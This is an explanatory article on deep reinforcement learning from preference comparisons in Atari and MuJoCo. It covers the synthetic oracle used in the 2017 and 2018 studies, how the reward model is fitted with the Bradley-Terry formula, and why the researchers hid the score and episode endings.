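# Deep reinforcement learning from preference comparisons in Atari and MuJoCo with synthetic oracle labels

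## What were these experiments meant to find out?

Deep reinforcement learning from preference comparisons trains a software agent using judgements about which of two short clips of its behaviour is better, instead of giving it a score to maximise. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to large problems in two studies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari video games and simulated robots. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) returned to Atari with a revised method. In most of the runs, a program called the synthetic oracle, rather than a person, picked the better clip by checking the score that the researchers had withheld from the agent.

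Learning Pong from preference comparisons makes sense as a test, even though the game already has a score. The method is meant for tasks without a score, where nobody can measure exactly how well it has worked. In Pong, anyone can measure this by checking the score.

### Reinforcement learning in one Atari game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the Atari 2600 game Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers, and has to surface before the air runs out. At each time step the agent receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and sends back an action, which is a joystick position with or without the fire button. The game then advances slightly, and the agent receives a reward equal to the increase in score. One game from start to finish is an episode.

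The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the pixels as input, and training makes the network more likely to choose actions that tend to lead to more reward.

The return, which is the total reward over an episode or a fixed stretch of play, measures how well an agent does. A submarine that always chases the nearest fish may get its next reward quickly, but its return is low because it runs out of air. During training, most algorithms also discount later rewards, so the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.99 on Atari, so a reward 100 steps ahead, a little under seven seconds of play, counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

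In this loop, the agent can learn the goal of the game only from the reward, so it cannot work out the goal if the reward is wrong or missing.

### Atari and MuJoCo

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that made Atari games a standard test. The software lets a program play the games through an emulator of the console. The program receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and gets a reward that is usually the change in score since the last frame. The console ran at 60 frames a second and the emulator at up to 6,000, so an agent could play up to a hundred hours of game time in one hour.

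Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems that were varied, interesting in themselves, and made by somebody other than the experimenter. A researcher who designs both the task and the algorithm can fit one to the other without noticing, whereas the programmers who wrote Seaquest had no learning algorithm to favour.

Atari games became central to the field after Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on raw pixels and got the best results then known on six of seven games, using the same architecture and settings for all seven. Researchers run the games on a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. By 2017, when the first preference study appeared, most publications on reinforcement learning since the platform's release had used it for their evidence, according to a thesis from that year, *Exploration in Feature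 Space for Reinforcement Learning*. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, pointed out that research groups had come to evaluate agents on it in quite different ways, which is a good reason to trust comparisons within one study more than comparisons between two.

Atari games were also still hard for agents in 2017, especially games with long stretches without any reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 games to a 2020 paper.

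MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics simulator first described by Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) in *MuJoCo*. It computes how a jointed body moves under the forces at its joints and what happens when the body touches the ground. The agent observes quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Its action is a set of continuous numbers, the forces to apply, whereas an Atari agent picks one of 18 actions. As with Atari, researchers already tested algorithms on simulated physics tasks. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, solved more than 20 such tasks with a single algorithm, and Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, later packaged a set of MuJoCo tasks as benchmarks. MuJoCo became free to use only in October 2021, when DeepMind acquired it. Its code became open source in May 2022, according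 to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the software.

The MuJoCo and Atari tasks test different parts of a learning method. In the MuJoCo robot tasks, the reward is a short formula over distances, positions and velocities, which the agent observes more or less directly. In Atari, the reward depends on events, such as a torpedo hitting a fish or a brick breaking, that a network has to learn to recognize from the pixels.

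### The problem, and the proposed answer

The Atari and MuJoCo tasks come with a reward, but many tasks that people want done do not. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. A designer can try a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the agent will often find behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

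One way around this is to demonstrate the task, then train the agent to copy the demonstrations or to maximize a reward inferred from them. This works only where a person can perform the task. A person can quickly judge how well a simulated body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape is moving, but could hardly control it to give a demonstration. Ibarz and colleagues added that an agent that only imitates cannot get much better than the person it imitates.

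Another way is to have a person give the reward while the agent trains, but this would take too long. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A person who watched at normal speed and scored every step would need more than five weeks, working day and night, for one run of one game.

In the proposed method, a judge sees two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from these answers to estimate the reward for every step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise that estimate.

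The judge answers questions about a small sample of the behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. The judge does not need to be able to play the game or put a number on how well it is going. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use, that took little of their time, and that would still work on large problems.

The last requirement was the open one, because the basic idea was not new. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used an automated expert to compare pairs of short runs on four small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. As in the 2017 experiments, the reward was hidden from the learner and used only for evaluation. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an emulated expert ranked whole runs, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn to drive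 an underpowered car up a hill or to set drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. Two to four numbers describe the full state in each of these problems, while an Atari screen has 33,600 pixels. The 2017 experiments tested whether comparisons could train a deep network on a problem of that size.

### Hiding a reward that already exists

Christiano and colleagues ran some experiments on tasks with no reward function, training agents on comparisons collected from people. For example, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no built-in reward. They could assess the result only by watching videos. The videos showed that the robot did backflips, but not how close it came to the best achievable performance or how much performance it lost by learning from comparisons.

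In the main experiments, Christiano and colleagues took tasks with a known true reward, either the game score or the robot task's formula, and removed that reward from everything the agent received. The agent learned from comparisons alone, and they then used the true reward to grade the result. If the judge prefers whichever clip has the higher total reward under some reward function, an agent that has learned properly from those choices should collect a lot of that same reward, ideally nearly as much as an agent trained on it directly. Their stated aim was to come close to ordinary training with much scarcer feedback, not necessarily to beat it.

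Three training conditions recur in what follows.

- True reward: the agent trains in the usual way on the built-in reward. This is the yardstick for the other two.
- Oracle labels: the agent trains on a reward model, and the synthetic oracle answers each comparison in favour of the clip that earned more true reward.
- Human labels: the agent trains on a reward model, and people answer the comparisons. In the 2017 study most of them were contractors, who read a description of the task one or two sentences long and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs.

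The oracle condition, though it looks the most artificial of these, makes it easier to tell why an agent fails. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons an agent might do badly with human labels: the people made mistakes, they wanted something other than what the score rewards, the reward model fitted their answers poorly, or the agent failed to maximise a good learned reward. Oracle labels rule out the first two. A gap between the agent trained on the true reward and the one trained on oracle labels therefore comes from the method itself, and a further gap between oracle and human labels comes from the people.

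The researchers also had a practical reason to use synthetic labels. A program answers instantly and costs almost nothing, so they could repeat runs and vary the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues averaged their oracle results over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, while their human results come from a single run per task.

Training on the true reward does not set an upper limit on performance, because a learned reward can be easier to learn from if it gives credit for intermediate progress, an effect known as reward shaping. The oracle also compares clips using exactly the goal that the researchers later grade against. Success with it means that comparisons of short clips can carry enough information to teach the task, but does not show whether human contractors would supply that information.

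### The two studies

The 2017 paper was a collaboration between researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and at DeepMind, including Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. It covered eight MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of ready-made reinforcement learning problems. In five of them a simulated body has to travel (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), in one an arm has to keep its tip near a target (Reacher), and in two a single or double pendulum has to stay upright. The paper also covered the same seven Atari games as Mnih and colleagues: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

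Leike, Legg and Amodei also wrote the 2018 paper, with Borja Ibarz and Tobias Pohlen of DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI. They dropped the robots and used nine Atari games. Six came from the earlier list, and they left out only Space Invaders because they had no recordings of expert play for it. They needed recordings because their main question was whether demonstrations and comparisons work better together than apart. Some agents learned from demonstrations alone, some from comparisons alone and some from both, and none received the game's reward.

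Ibarz and colleagues chose the three new games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they are hard to explore. This difficulty also affects learning from comparisons, because an agent that moves at random in Montezuma's Revenge produces clips that look much the same, and a judge who sees only those clips, whether a person or a program, can give it very little useful feedback.

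## What does the synthetic oracle tell the agent, and what is hidden from it?

To compare two clips, the synthetic oracle adds up the true reward in each and picks the clip with the larger total. It does not discount rewards, so a point at the start of a clip counts as much as a point at the end. If the totals are equal, it labels the pair a tie. On Atari, a clip is 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds of play. On the robot tasks, a clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.

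The label is all that the oracle passes on. The reward model never receives the two totals or the margin between them.

### Three pairs of clips from Pong

In Pong, the reward is 1 when the agent knocks the ball past the opponent's paddle, −1 when the ball gets past the agent's paddle, and 0 otherwise.

| Clip 1 | Clip 2 | True reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent scores a point | A rally goes on | 1 and 0 | First |
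| The agent loses a point | A rally goes on | −1 and 0 | Second |
| The agent returns the ball | The ball approaches while the paddle sits at the wrong end of the screen | 0 and 0 | Tie |

In the last pair, one clip ends just before the ball passes the idle paddle. A person might prefer the clip in which the agent returned the ball, but the oracle counts only the reward inside each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the car hits it. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in its clip, while the crash comes too late to be counted, so a judge who adds up rewards prefers the clip with the wall.

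This defect is less serious than it sounds because the oracle does not have to look ahead. Once the reward model assigns low reward to losing a point, the reinforcement learning algorithm can learn that leaving the paddle in the wrong place leads to a lost point.

### Ties

Ties at zero become more frequent as rewards become rarer. If one step in 50 carries a reward and these steps fall at random, two single steps would both earn zero 96 percent of the time. Two 25-step clips would both earn zero only about 36 percent of the time, because each has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one reward. Christiano and colleagues reported that ties were fairly common in games with sparse rewards, but never a large majority of their data, because they compared clips rather than single moments.

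In the 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues found that the share of ties varied a lot between games. It was high in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse, and very low in Enduro, a racing game where points accrue continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed. Two Enduro clips that look nearly the same can therefore differ by one point, and the oracle labels the higher-scoring clip as preferred. The reward model did not learn many of the preferences based on such small differences, but it did learn about the events that matter most, such as crashes.

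Christiano and colleagues thought that ties were quite informative as long as they were not too common. They stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and fitted the reward model so that its predictions match the votes, which pushes it to give both clips about the same total reward. In the Pong example, the tie is evidence that neither returning the ball nor the position of the paddle earns reward in itself. Comparisons with a winner then show which events do earn reward. If every label were a tie, a reward model that gave the same reward to everything would fit the data perfectly, and the agent would have nothing to learn from.

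Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip is a workaround, though, because the probability model used to fit the reward has no separate outcome for a tie. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) criticises the model for this. Leaving out the tie option can also cause problems. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which deals with language models, argues that if judges must choose between equally good answers and do so at random, the learned reward will misrepresent how strong their preferences are.

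### What comparisons leave out

The oracle gives the same label when it compares rewards of 10 and 11 as when it compares rewards of 10 and 100. Ibarz and colleagues use this example to explain why the sizes of rewards are hard to learn from comparisons.

Suppose a game has prizes worth 10, 11 and 100 points, and each clip contains one prize. The labels give the order of the prizes, but prizes worth 1, 2 and 3 points would produce the same labels. To learn that the third prize is worth much more than the others, the reward model needs clips with totals in between. For example, if a clip with the 100-point prize beats a clip with nine 10-point prizes but loses to one with eleven, the large prize must be worth between nine and eleven of the small ones. Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips at random, so such pairs appeared only by chance, and few clips of under two seconds contain that many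 events.

Oddly, an oracle that never makes mistakes can reveal less about sizes than one that makes mistakes in the right way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved this by comparing error-free judges with judges who pick clip 2 over clip 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the totals for the two clips and β sets how reliable the judge is. With β at 0.1, such a judge prefers 11 to 10 about 52 percent of the time, and 100 to 10 more than 99.9 percent of the time. Anyone who asked often enough could read the margins off these frequencies. The synthetic oracle gives the same answer every time in both cases, so asking again adds nothing. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors of precisely this form, so it is not much of a reason to expect better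 results from human mistakes in a few thousand labels.

The missing sizes matter when an agent has to weigh a gain against a risk. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble gains 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and loses 0.5 on average if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case. An error-free oracle produces the same labels in both cases, because a win beats playing safe and playing safe beats a loss, so the agent could not learn from any number of these labels whether to gamble.

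In the 2017 Atari experiments, the handicap was smaller than this suggests, because Christiano and colleagues followed the usual practice of clipping every game reward to between −1 and 1. Even the agent trained on the true reward learned only that a reward was good, not how good. They did not think clipping would suit the robot tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning.

Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. If the reward for every step goes up by 1, the totals of two 25-step clips both go up by 25, and the label stays the same. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the learned rewards so that they averaged zero. The choice of zero point doesn't affect which policy is best when all episodes are equally long, but it can reverse the goal when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Knox and colleagues describe an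 agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, so it should hurry. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons of equally long clips would produce the same labels for both tasks.

### Hiding the score

The experiments are a fair test of comparisons only if the agent cannot learn the goal any other way. The standard tasks contained several other clues to the goal, so the researchers changed the tasks to remove these clues.

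The most obvious clue to the reward was the score on the Atari screen. A network could learn to predict the reward from the changing digits while learning almost nothing else about the game, so both studies covered the score with a black background. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, which presumably drops when the player shoots one, and the speedometer in Enduro, where speed determines how fast the player earns points.

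Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, later showed that this precaution was worth taking. They trained reward models on Breakout and Seaquest with the score visible, then blurred parts of the picture to see which ones affected the output. In Seaquest, the model relied most consistently on the score display. In Breakout, it relied on the ball, apparently because the game updates the displayed score one step after giving the reward, too late for the model to use.

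When Michaud and colleagues hid the score from their trained Seaquest reward model, its output became much noisier. An agent trained on that noisy output still got a return of 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible, so the model had learned to use more than the displayed score. They trained their models on exact reward values rather than comparisons, and a model trained on only a few thousand labels might not learn to rely on the score as easily.

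Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that if the patch covering the score was slightly misaligned between the expert recordings and the agent's own screen, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### Hiding the end of the game

The end-of-episode signal is a less obvious leak. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it means that no more reward will follow. *Dopamine* (2018) describes two conventions for Atari, ending the episode when the game is over or, for training, whenever the player loses a life. With either convention, if the rewards are otherwise positive, the agent learns to stay alive even though nobody has labelled death as bad.

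Other researchers had noticed how much it helps to end an episode when the agent loses a life. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that this makes an agent risk-averse, because everything after the end of the episode is worth zero. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), an agent trained this way on Breakout improved much faster than one whose episodes ended only with the game.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) noted in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 for dying is enough to get a high score in Breakout, because a player survives by hitting the ball and so breaks bricks. If the rewards are negative, the agent will try to end the episode as soon as possible.

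The end signal is a problem because comparisons don't set the reward model's zero point. An untrained reward model can output mostly positive or mostly negative numbers. With the end signal left in, mostly positive rewards might have taught an agent to play decent Breakout without any useful labels, and mostly negative rewards might have taught it to lose on purpose.

Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, therefore hid both life losses and episode ends from the agent. The game still restarted when it was over, but for the agent it was one continuous episode. This also made the zero point harmless, since nothing the agent did could shorten or lengthen the episode. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with the zero point may partly explain why researchers so often give tasks a fixed length, although Christiano and colleagues gave the leak as their reason.

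### Penalties in place of endings

Without the end signal, dying in an Atari game does the agent little harm, because a new game starts and it can go on collecting points. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the reward that the oracle reads, so that the end of an episode lowers the total of the clip that contains it. The agent could then learn that dying is bad, but only from the labels. This works only if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by dying, and in Seaquest it did not.

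Neither study applied the penalty to Pong. A likely reason is that a game ends when either side reaches 21 points, so the penalty would have punished the agent for winning as well as losing. The penalty is also unnecessary in Pong because the agent already loses reward for every point it concedes.

In the OpenAI Gym versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when certain measurements leave a set range, for example because the robot has fallen over. This ending would also give the agent information about the task, so Christiano and colleagues let the episode continue and penalised the robot for being out of range.

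They removed the torque penalties from the robot tasks for a different reason. The standard reward formulas subtract reward for large torques, which are strong turning forces at the joints. The oracle could easily have included this penalty in its totals, but a person watching a clip cannot see torques directly, so the original formulas were a poor stand-in for what a human judge would prefer. Because of all these changes, the robots' results are not directly comparable with published scores on the standard Gym tasks.

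### How much of the true reward gets through?

The agent learns "without access to the reward" in the sense that the reward is not among its inputs, but the true reward still determines every label the oracle gives. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle makes the true reward "indirectly available" to the agent, but argue that it does so only in small amounts. In their longest labelling schedule, the oracle compared 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, which is at most 340,000 steps out of 50 million, or about 0.7 percent.

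The labels contain even less information than this suggests. An agent that saw the rewards directly would get 50 of them over 50 steps of play, whereas the oracle gives one of three answers for the same 50 steps. Each answer carries at most 1.6 bits, so all 6,800 labels would fit into about 1.3 kilobytes.

Ibarz and colleagues argued that a fair competitor would be an agent that sees the true reward on only 1 percent of its training steps. They said this agent would perform very poorly, which is plausible, but they did not report results for it.

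Another reason to be careful about giving the labels all the credit is that the games themselves contain hints about how to play them. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with no reward and no end signal, only a bonus for reaching situations that the agent could not predict well. The agents collected more game reward than random play in 70 or 75 percent of the games, depending on how they processed the screen. In Breakout, breaking bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, and losing takes the agent back to a familiar wall of bricks, so the bonus favors playing well. Beating random play is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the goal from comparisons, much weaker than coming close to the agent trained on the true reward.

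Christiano and colleagues mostly used training settings already known to work well on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, where people can check a setting against the true reward. Somebody who applied the method to a task without a score would have to hope that the same settings carried over. They would also have to replace the oracle, whose labels never contradict each other, although later researchers built simulated teachers designed to make mistakes.

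## How is a reward function learned from comparisons of short clips?

The oracle's labels rank pairs of clips, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues used the labels to train a neural network, the reward model, to produce these rewards, and trained the policy, a second neural network, alongside it.

Three processes run at the same time:

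1. The policy plays. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this learned reward.
2. A second program cuts clips out of the play, picks pairs of them and passes the pairs to the judge, who labels them.
3. A third program adjusts the reward model to fit the labels, and the policy goes on training with the updated version.

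These processes run asynchronously. On the hardware that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, the third process typically handled one label for every ten steps of play, so it processed labels about five million times over a run of 50 million steps. A run with 5,500 labels therefore used each label about 900 times on average.

In Pong, the agent starts by moving its paddle at random and loses nearly every point. Occasionally it scores by luck, and the oracle prefers the clip that shows this. The reward model starts to assign higher reward to screens where the ball gets past the opponent, and the policy gets better at producing them. The reward model learns only about situations the policy reaches. As the policy improves, its clips show longer rallies and more points, so the next labels compare better play.

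### From two totals to a probability

To compare the reward model's numbers with a label, Christiano and colleagues turned them into a prediction of the judge's choice. They added up the learned rewards over each clip, giving totals S₁ and S₂, and set the probability that the judge prefers the first clip to

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It depends only on the difference between the two totals, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a difference of 2.3 gives odds of ten to one, the same as a gap of 400 Elo points. Like the oracle, the formula does not discount later steps.

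The fitting process then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is a sum over all labelled pairs of

−(μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)).

μ₁ and μ₂ record the label. They are 1 and 0 if the judge preferred the first clip, 0 and 1 if the judge preferred the second, and ½ and ½ for a tie. Human judges could also say that they couldn't compare the clips, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the judge's choice.

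Suppose the learned rewards add up to 1.2 in the first clip and 0.2 in the second. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, so P is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.731. The researchers did not use this number directly. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, and half of those random answers would favour the first clip, so the prediction becomes

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

The loss for this pair is −ln 0.708, or 0.345, if the oracle prefers the first clip, and −ln 0.292, or 1.231, if it prefers the second. A tie gives the average of the two, 0.788. A reward model that gave both clips the same total reward would have a loss of 0.693 whatever the label.

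### Which step earned the reward?

A label applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which of the 25 steps made the difference. The formula handles this crudely, by summing the learned reward over each clip. When the judge prefers the first clip, raising the learned reward on any of its steps lowers the loss by the same amount, so fitting pushes up the reward equally for all 25 steps and pushes down the reward for all the steps of the other clip.

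Training on other comparisons leads the network to predict different rewards for different steps in a clip. In Pong, screens with the ball in midfield appear in clips where the agent wins a point, loses one or does neither, so the changes to their predicted rewards mostly cancel out. Those changes add up for screens where the ball passes the opponent's paddle, because the clips containing them usually win their comparisons. This works even if no screen repeats exactly, since the network tends to give similar outputs for screens that look alike.

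The method does not distinguish events that score points from events that come just before them. If a good return of the ball usually leads to a point within the same clip, screens showing good returns also appear more often in preferred clips, so they receive some of the learned reward. This can help the agent because the reward arrives before the point does, but it can also spread reward over moments that earn nothing in the game.

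### Assuming mistakes that the oracle never makes

The assumption that 10 percent of answers are random was meant to account for human error. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows, but Christiano and colleagues expected people to make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is obviously better, for instance by pressing the wrong key. Ibarz and colleagues kept the assumption in 2018 to keep the reward model from overfitting to mistaken labels.

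Both studies also made this assumption with the synthetic oracle, which makes no mistakes. It keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on a pair where the oracle prefers one clip can't drop below 0.051. This is harmless because the assumption doesn't change which clip the reward model favours, and it barely changes the training on pairs that the model already gets right.

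The assumption matters much more when the reward model is confidently wrong. The table shows how fast the loss from one label falls as the gap between the two totals moves in the right direction.

| Lead of the wrong clip in learned reward | Push, plain formula | Push with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Discounting a label that contradicts a very confident prediction is sensible with human judges, because the label may well be a mistake. The oracle's label is always right, and in this case it is also the most useful kind, since it reveals a serious error in the reward model. Yet the formula removes almost nine tenths of its effect. It is hard to know how often this happened, because other parts of the method keep the totals from drifting far apart. Christiano and colleagues tested several parts of their method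 by removing them one at a time, but they did not test the 10 percent assumption this way.

### Why the learned reward has no natural scale

The Bradley-Terry formula also fits the oracle badly on close comparisons. It treats a narrow win as nearly a coin flip, while the oracle always picks the higher-scoring clip. Suppose the reward model already ranks every decided pair correctly. Doubling all its outputs would double the gaps between clips and bring every prediction closer to certainty, so the loss on those pairs would fall. Each further doubling would lower it again. The size of the learned rewards therefore depends on how long the network trains and how strongly the researchers regularize it, not on anything in the game.

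Skalse and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the results of error-free comparisons.

Such a multiplication also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does affect how the algorithms learn. The algorithm used on Atari adds a small entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages the agent to vary its actions and so keep exploring. If the learned rewards are tiny, the bonus dominates and the agent keeps acting almost at random. If they are huge, the bonus has a negligible effect, and the policy may settle on the first thing that works. The size of the rewards also affects how far each update moves the network.

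Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average. They used 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. A reward of 1 on one step in 400 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Rescaling let them keep the settings they used with the true reward, instead of adjusting the learning rate and entropy bonus. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they said they chose by experiment and was important for stable training.

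*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes how easily this step goes wrong. Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 method as a side project, and his training runs failed for a couple of months because of mistakes in normalising the rewards and the reward model's pixel input. The mistakes were hard to notice because the reward model predicted the labels accurately throughout.

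The reward model's accuracy in predicting comparisons depends on which clip has the larger total predicted reward, and rescaling the rewards does not change that. Checking accuracy alone therefore cannot reveal that the scale of the rewards makes them unusable for the agent.

### Why an unknown constant can matter

The labels also do not determine the learned reward's zero point, and neither does the Bradley-Terry formula. For two 25-step clips, adding a constant c to the learned reward at every step multiplies every term of the formula by exp(25c). This factor cancels out, so the probability and the loss do not change.

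This happens only when the clips are equally long. Skalse and colleagues also considered judges who can compare clips of any length, including an empty clip. Comparing a single step with an empty clip shows whether the step is worth more than zero, which fixes the zero point. The judges in the two Atari studies never made such a comparison.

In these experiments, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is harmless because the agent experiences each game as one endless episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant adds c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + …, or 100c, to the value of every action in every situation, so the ranking of the actions does not change.

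If the agent could end episodes early, the constant added to the learned reward could reverse the agent's goal. Setting the average learned reward to zero would not prevent this, because about half the steps in a typical run may then have a negative reward, and an agent in a poor position could gain by ending the episode.

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of methods for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, describes two standard test tasks in which the end of an episode reveals the goal: balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill. An agent can succeed at either task once its reward has the right sign, which is a single bit of information. The documentation also cites an experiment in which a method for learning from demonstrations reached a third of the expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations, because its rewards happened to be biased in the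 right direction. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train on comparisons with episodes of varying length.

### Keeping a large network from memorising a few labels

The reward model for Atari takes the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It processes them with four convolutional layers of 16 filters each, which detect local patterns, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output. The network has more than 60,000 adjustable weights but only a few thousand labels to fit them to, so it could easily memorise the labelled clips and give meaningless rewards everywhere else.

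A much smaller network, with two layers of 64 units, was enough for the robots. It takes the agent's observation and action as input, whereas the Atari network takes only the screens. The true rewards in the robot tasks are at most quadratic functions of the observed quantities, so Christiano and colleagues could have fitted a simple formula. They used a network so that the same method could also learn behaviour such as backflips, for which no simple formula was known.

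Christiano and colleagues guarded against memorisation in several ways. They trained three reward models instead of one, each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. With 700 labels, for example, a program makes 700 random draws, so some labels come up several times and others not at all. On average, such a sample misses about 1/e, or 37 percent, of the labels. They held out the same fraction to check each model, presumably the labels its sample had missed.

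The learned reward is the average of the three models' outputs. Each model has its own arbitrary scale and zero point, so the researchers normalised the outputs separately before averaging. Otherwise the model with the largest numbers would have dominated the average.

Christiano and colleagues also used the held-out labels to set the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pushes the network towards simpler functions. A fixed penalty would be hard to choose in advance because the number of labels grows during training. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. They raised it when the ratio exceeded 1.5, a sign of memorisation, and lowered it when the ratio fell below 1.1, which suggests that the network could fit the labels more closely. The penalty also limits the growth of the learned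 rewards, which the error-free labels alone would not do.

On Atari, the reward network also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too much on any one of them. The two clips in a pair should go through identical copies of the network, but Rahtz's first version switched off different parts for each clip. When he changed it to switch off the same parts for both, training broke down completely, even though prediction accuracy looked the same as before.

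### Which pairs to label, and when

Christiano and colleagues also used the three reward models to choose which pairs to label. They sampled ten times as many pairs as they needed, had each model predict the winner, and sent the judge the pairs whose predictions varied most. If the three models put the chance that the first clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the label will contradict at least one of them. If all three put it at 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair stays unlabelled, even though each model is as unsure as it can be. The researchers called this a crude approximation of the ideal, which would be to pick the pairs whose labels were expected to improve the reward model most. Whether the selection helped at all is part of the question of how few labels were enough.

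The first labels compare clips of an untrained policy, and the reward model trains on them before the agent starts to learn. The researchers chose this order because an agent that starts out on the random outputs of an untrained reward model might learn a bad policy that it never recovers from. On the robots, 175 of the 700 labels came from this stage. On Atari, this stage used 500 labels, and the reward model went through them 200 times.

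After that, labels arrive at a declining rate. On Atari, the rate after T steps is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000),

so it has halved after 5 million steps and is down to a tenth after 45 million. For the robots, the constant is 2 million. With the Atari schedule, roughly 30 percent of the labels collected during training fall in the first tenth of the run, and only 7 or 8 percent in the last fifth. Christiano and colleagues wanted a decent reward model early, because everything the agent learns depends on it, but they also had to keep some labels for the situations that the agent reaches only once it plays well. The schedule is a compromise between the two. With human judges it was only approximate, since contractors worked at uneven speeds.

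On Atari they also discarded old labels and trained the reward model on only the most recent 3,000, because a few new labels about new behaviour would otherwise have carried little weight among thousands of old ones. In a run with 5,500 labels, the last of the 500 comparisons from the untrained policy dropped out after about 15 million steps, a little under a third of the way through. Runs with 1,400 labels or fewer never reached that limit, so they kept every label. The drawback of discarding labels is that the reward model may gradually forget what it learned from them, such as how bad the agent's early play was.

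### Training an agent on a reward that keeps changing

The reward for an event can change whenever new labels come in, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it stays the same throughout training. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because they expected these methods to cope better with the changes. Policy gradient methods run the current policy for a while, make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and then run the updated policy. They do not reuse old experience, so they do not learn from outdated rewards.

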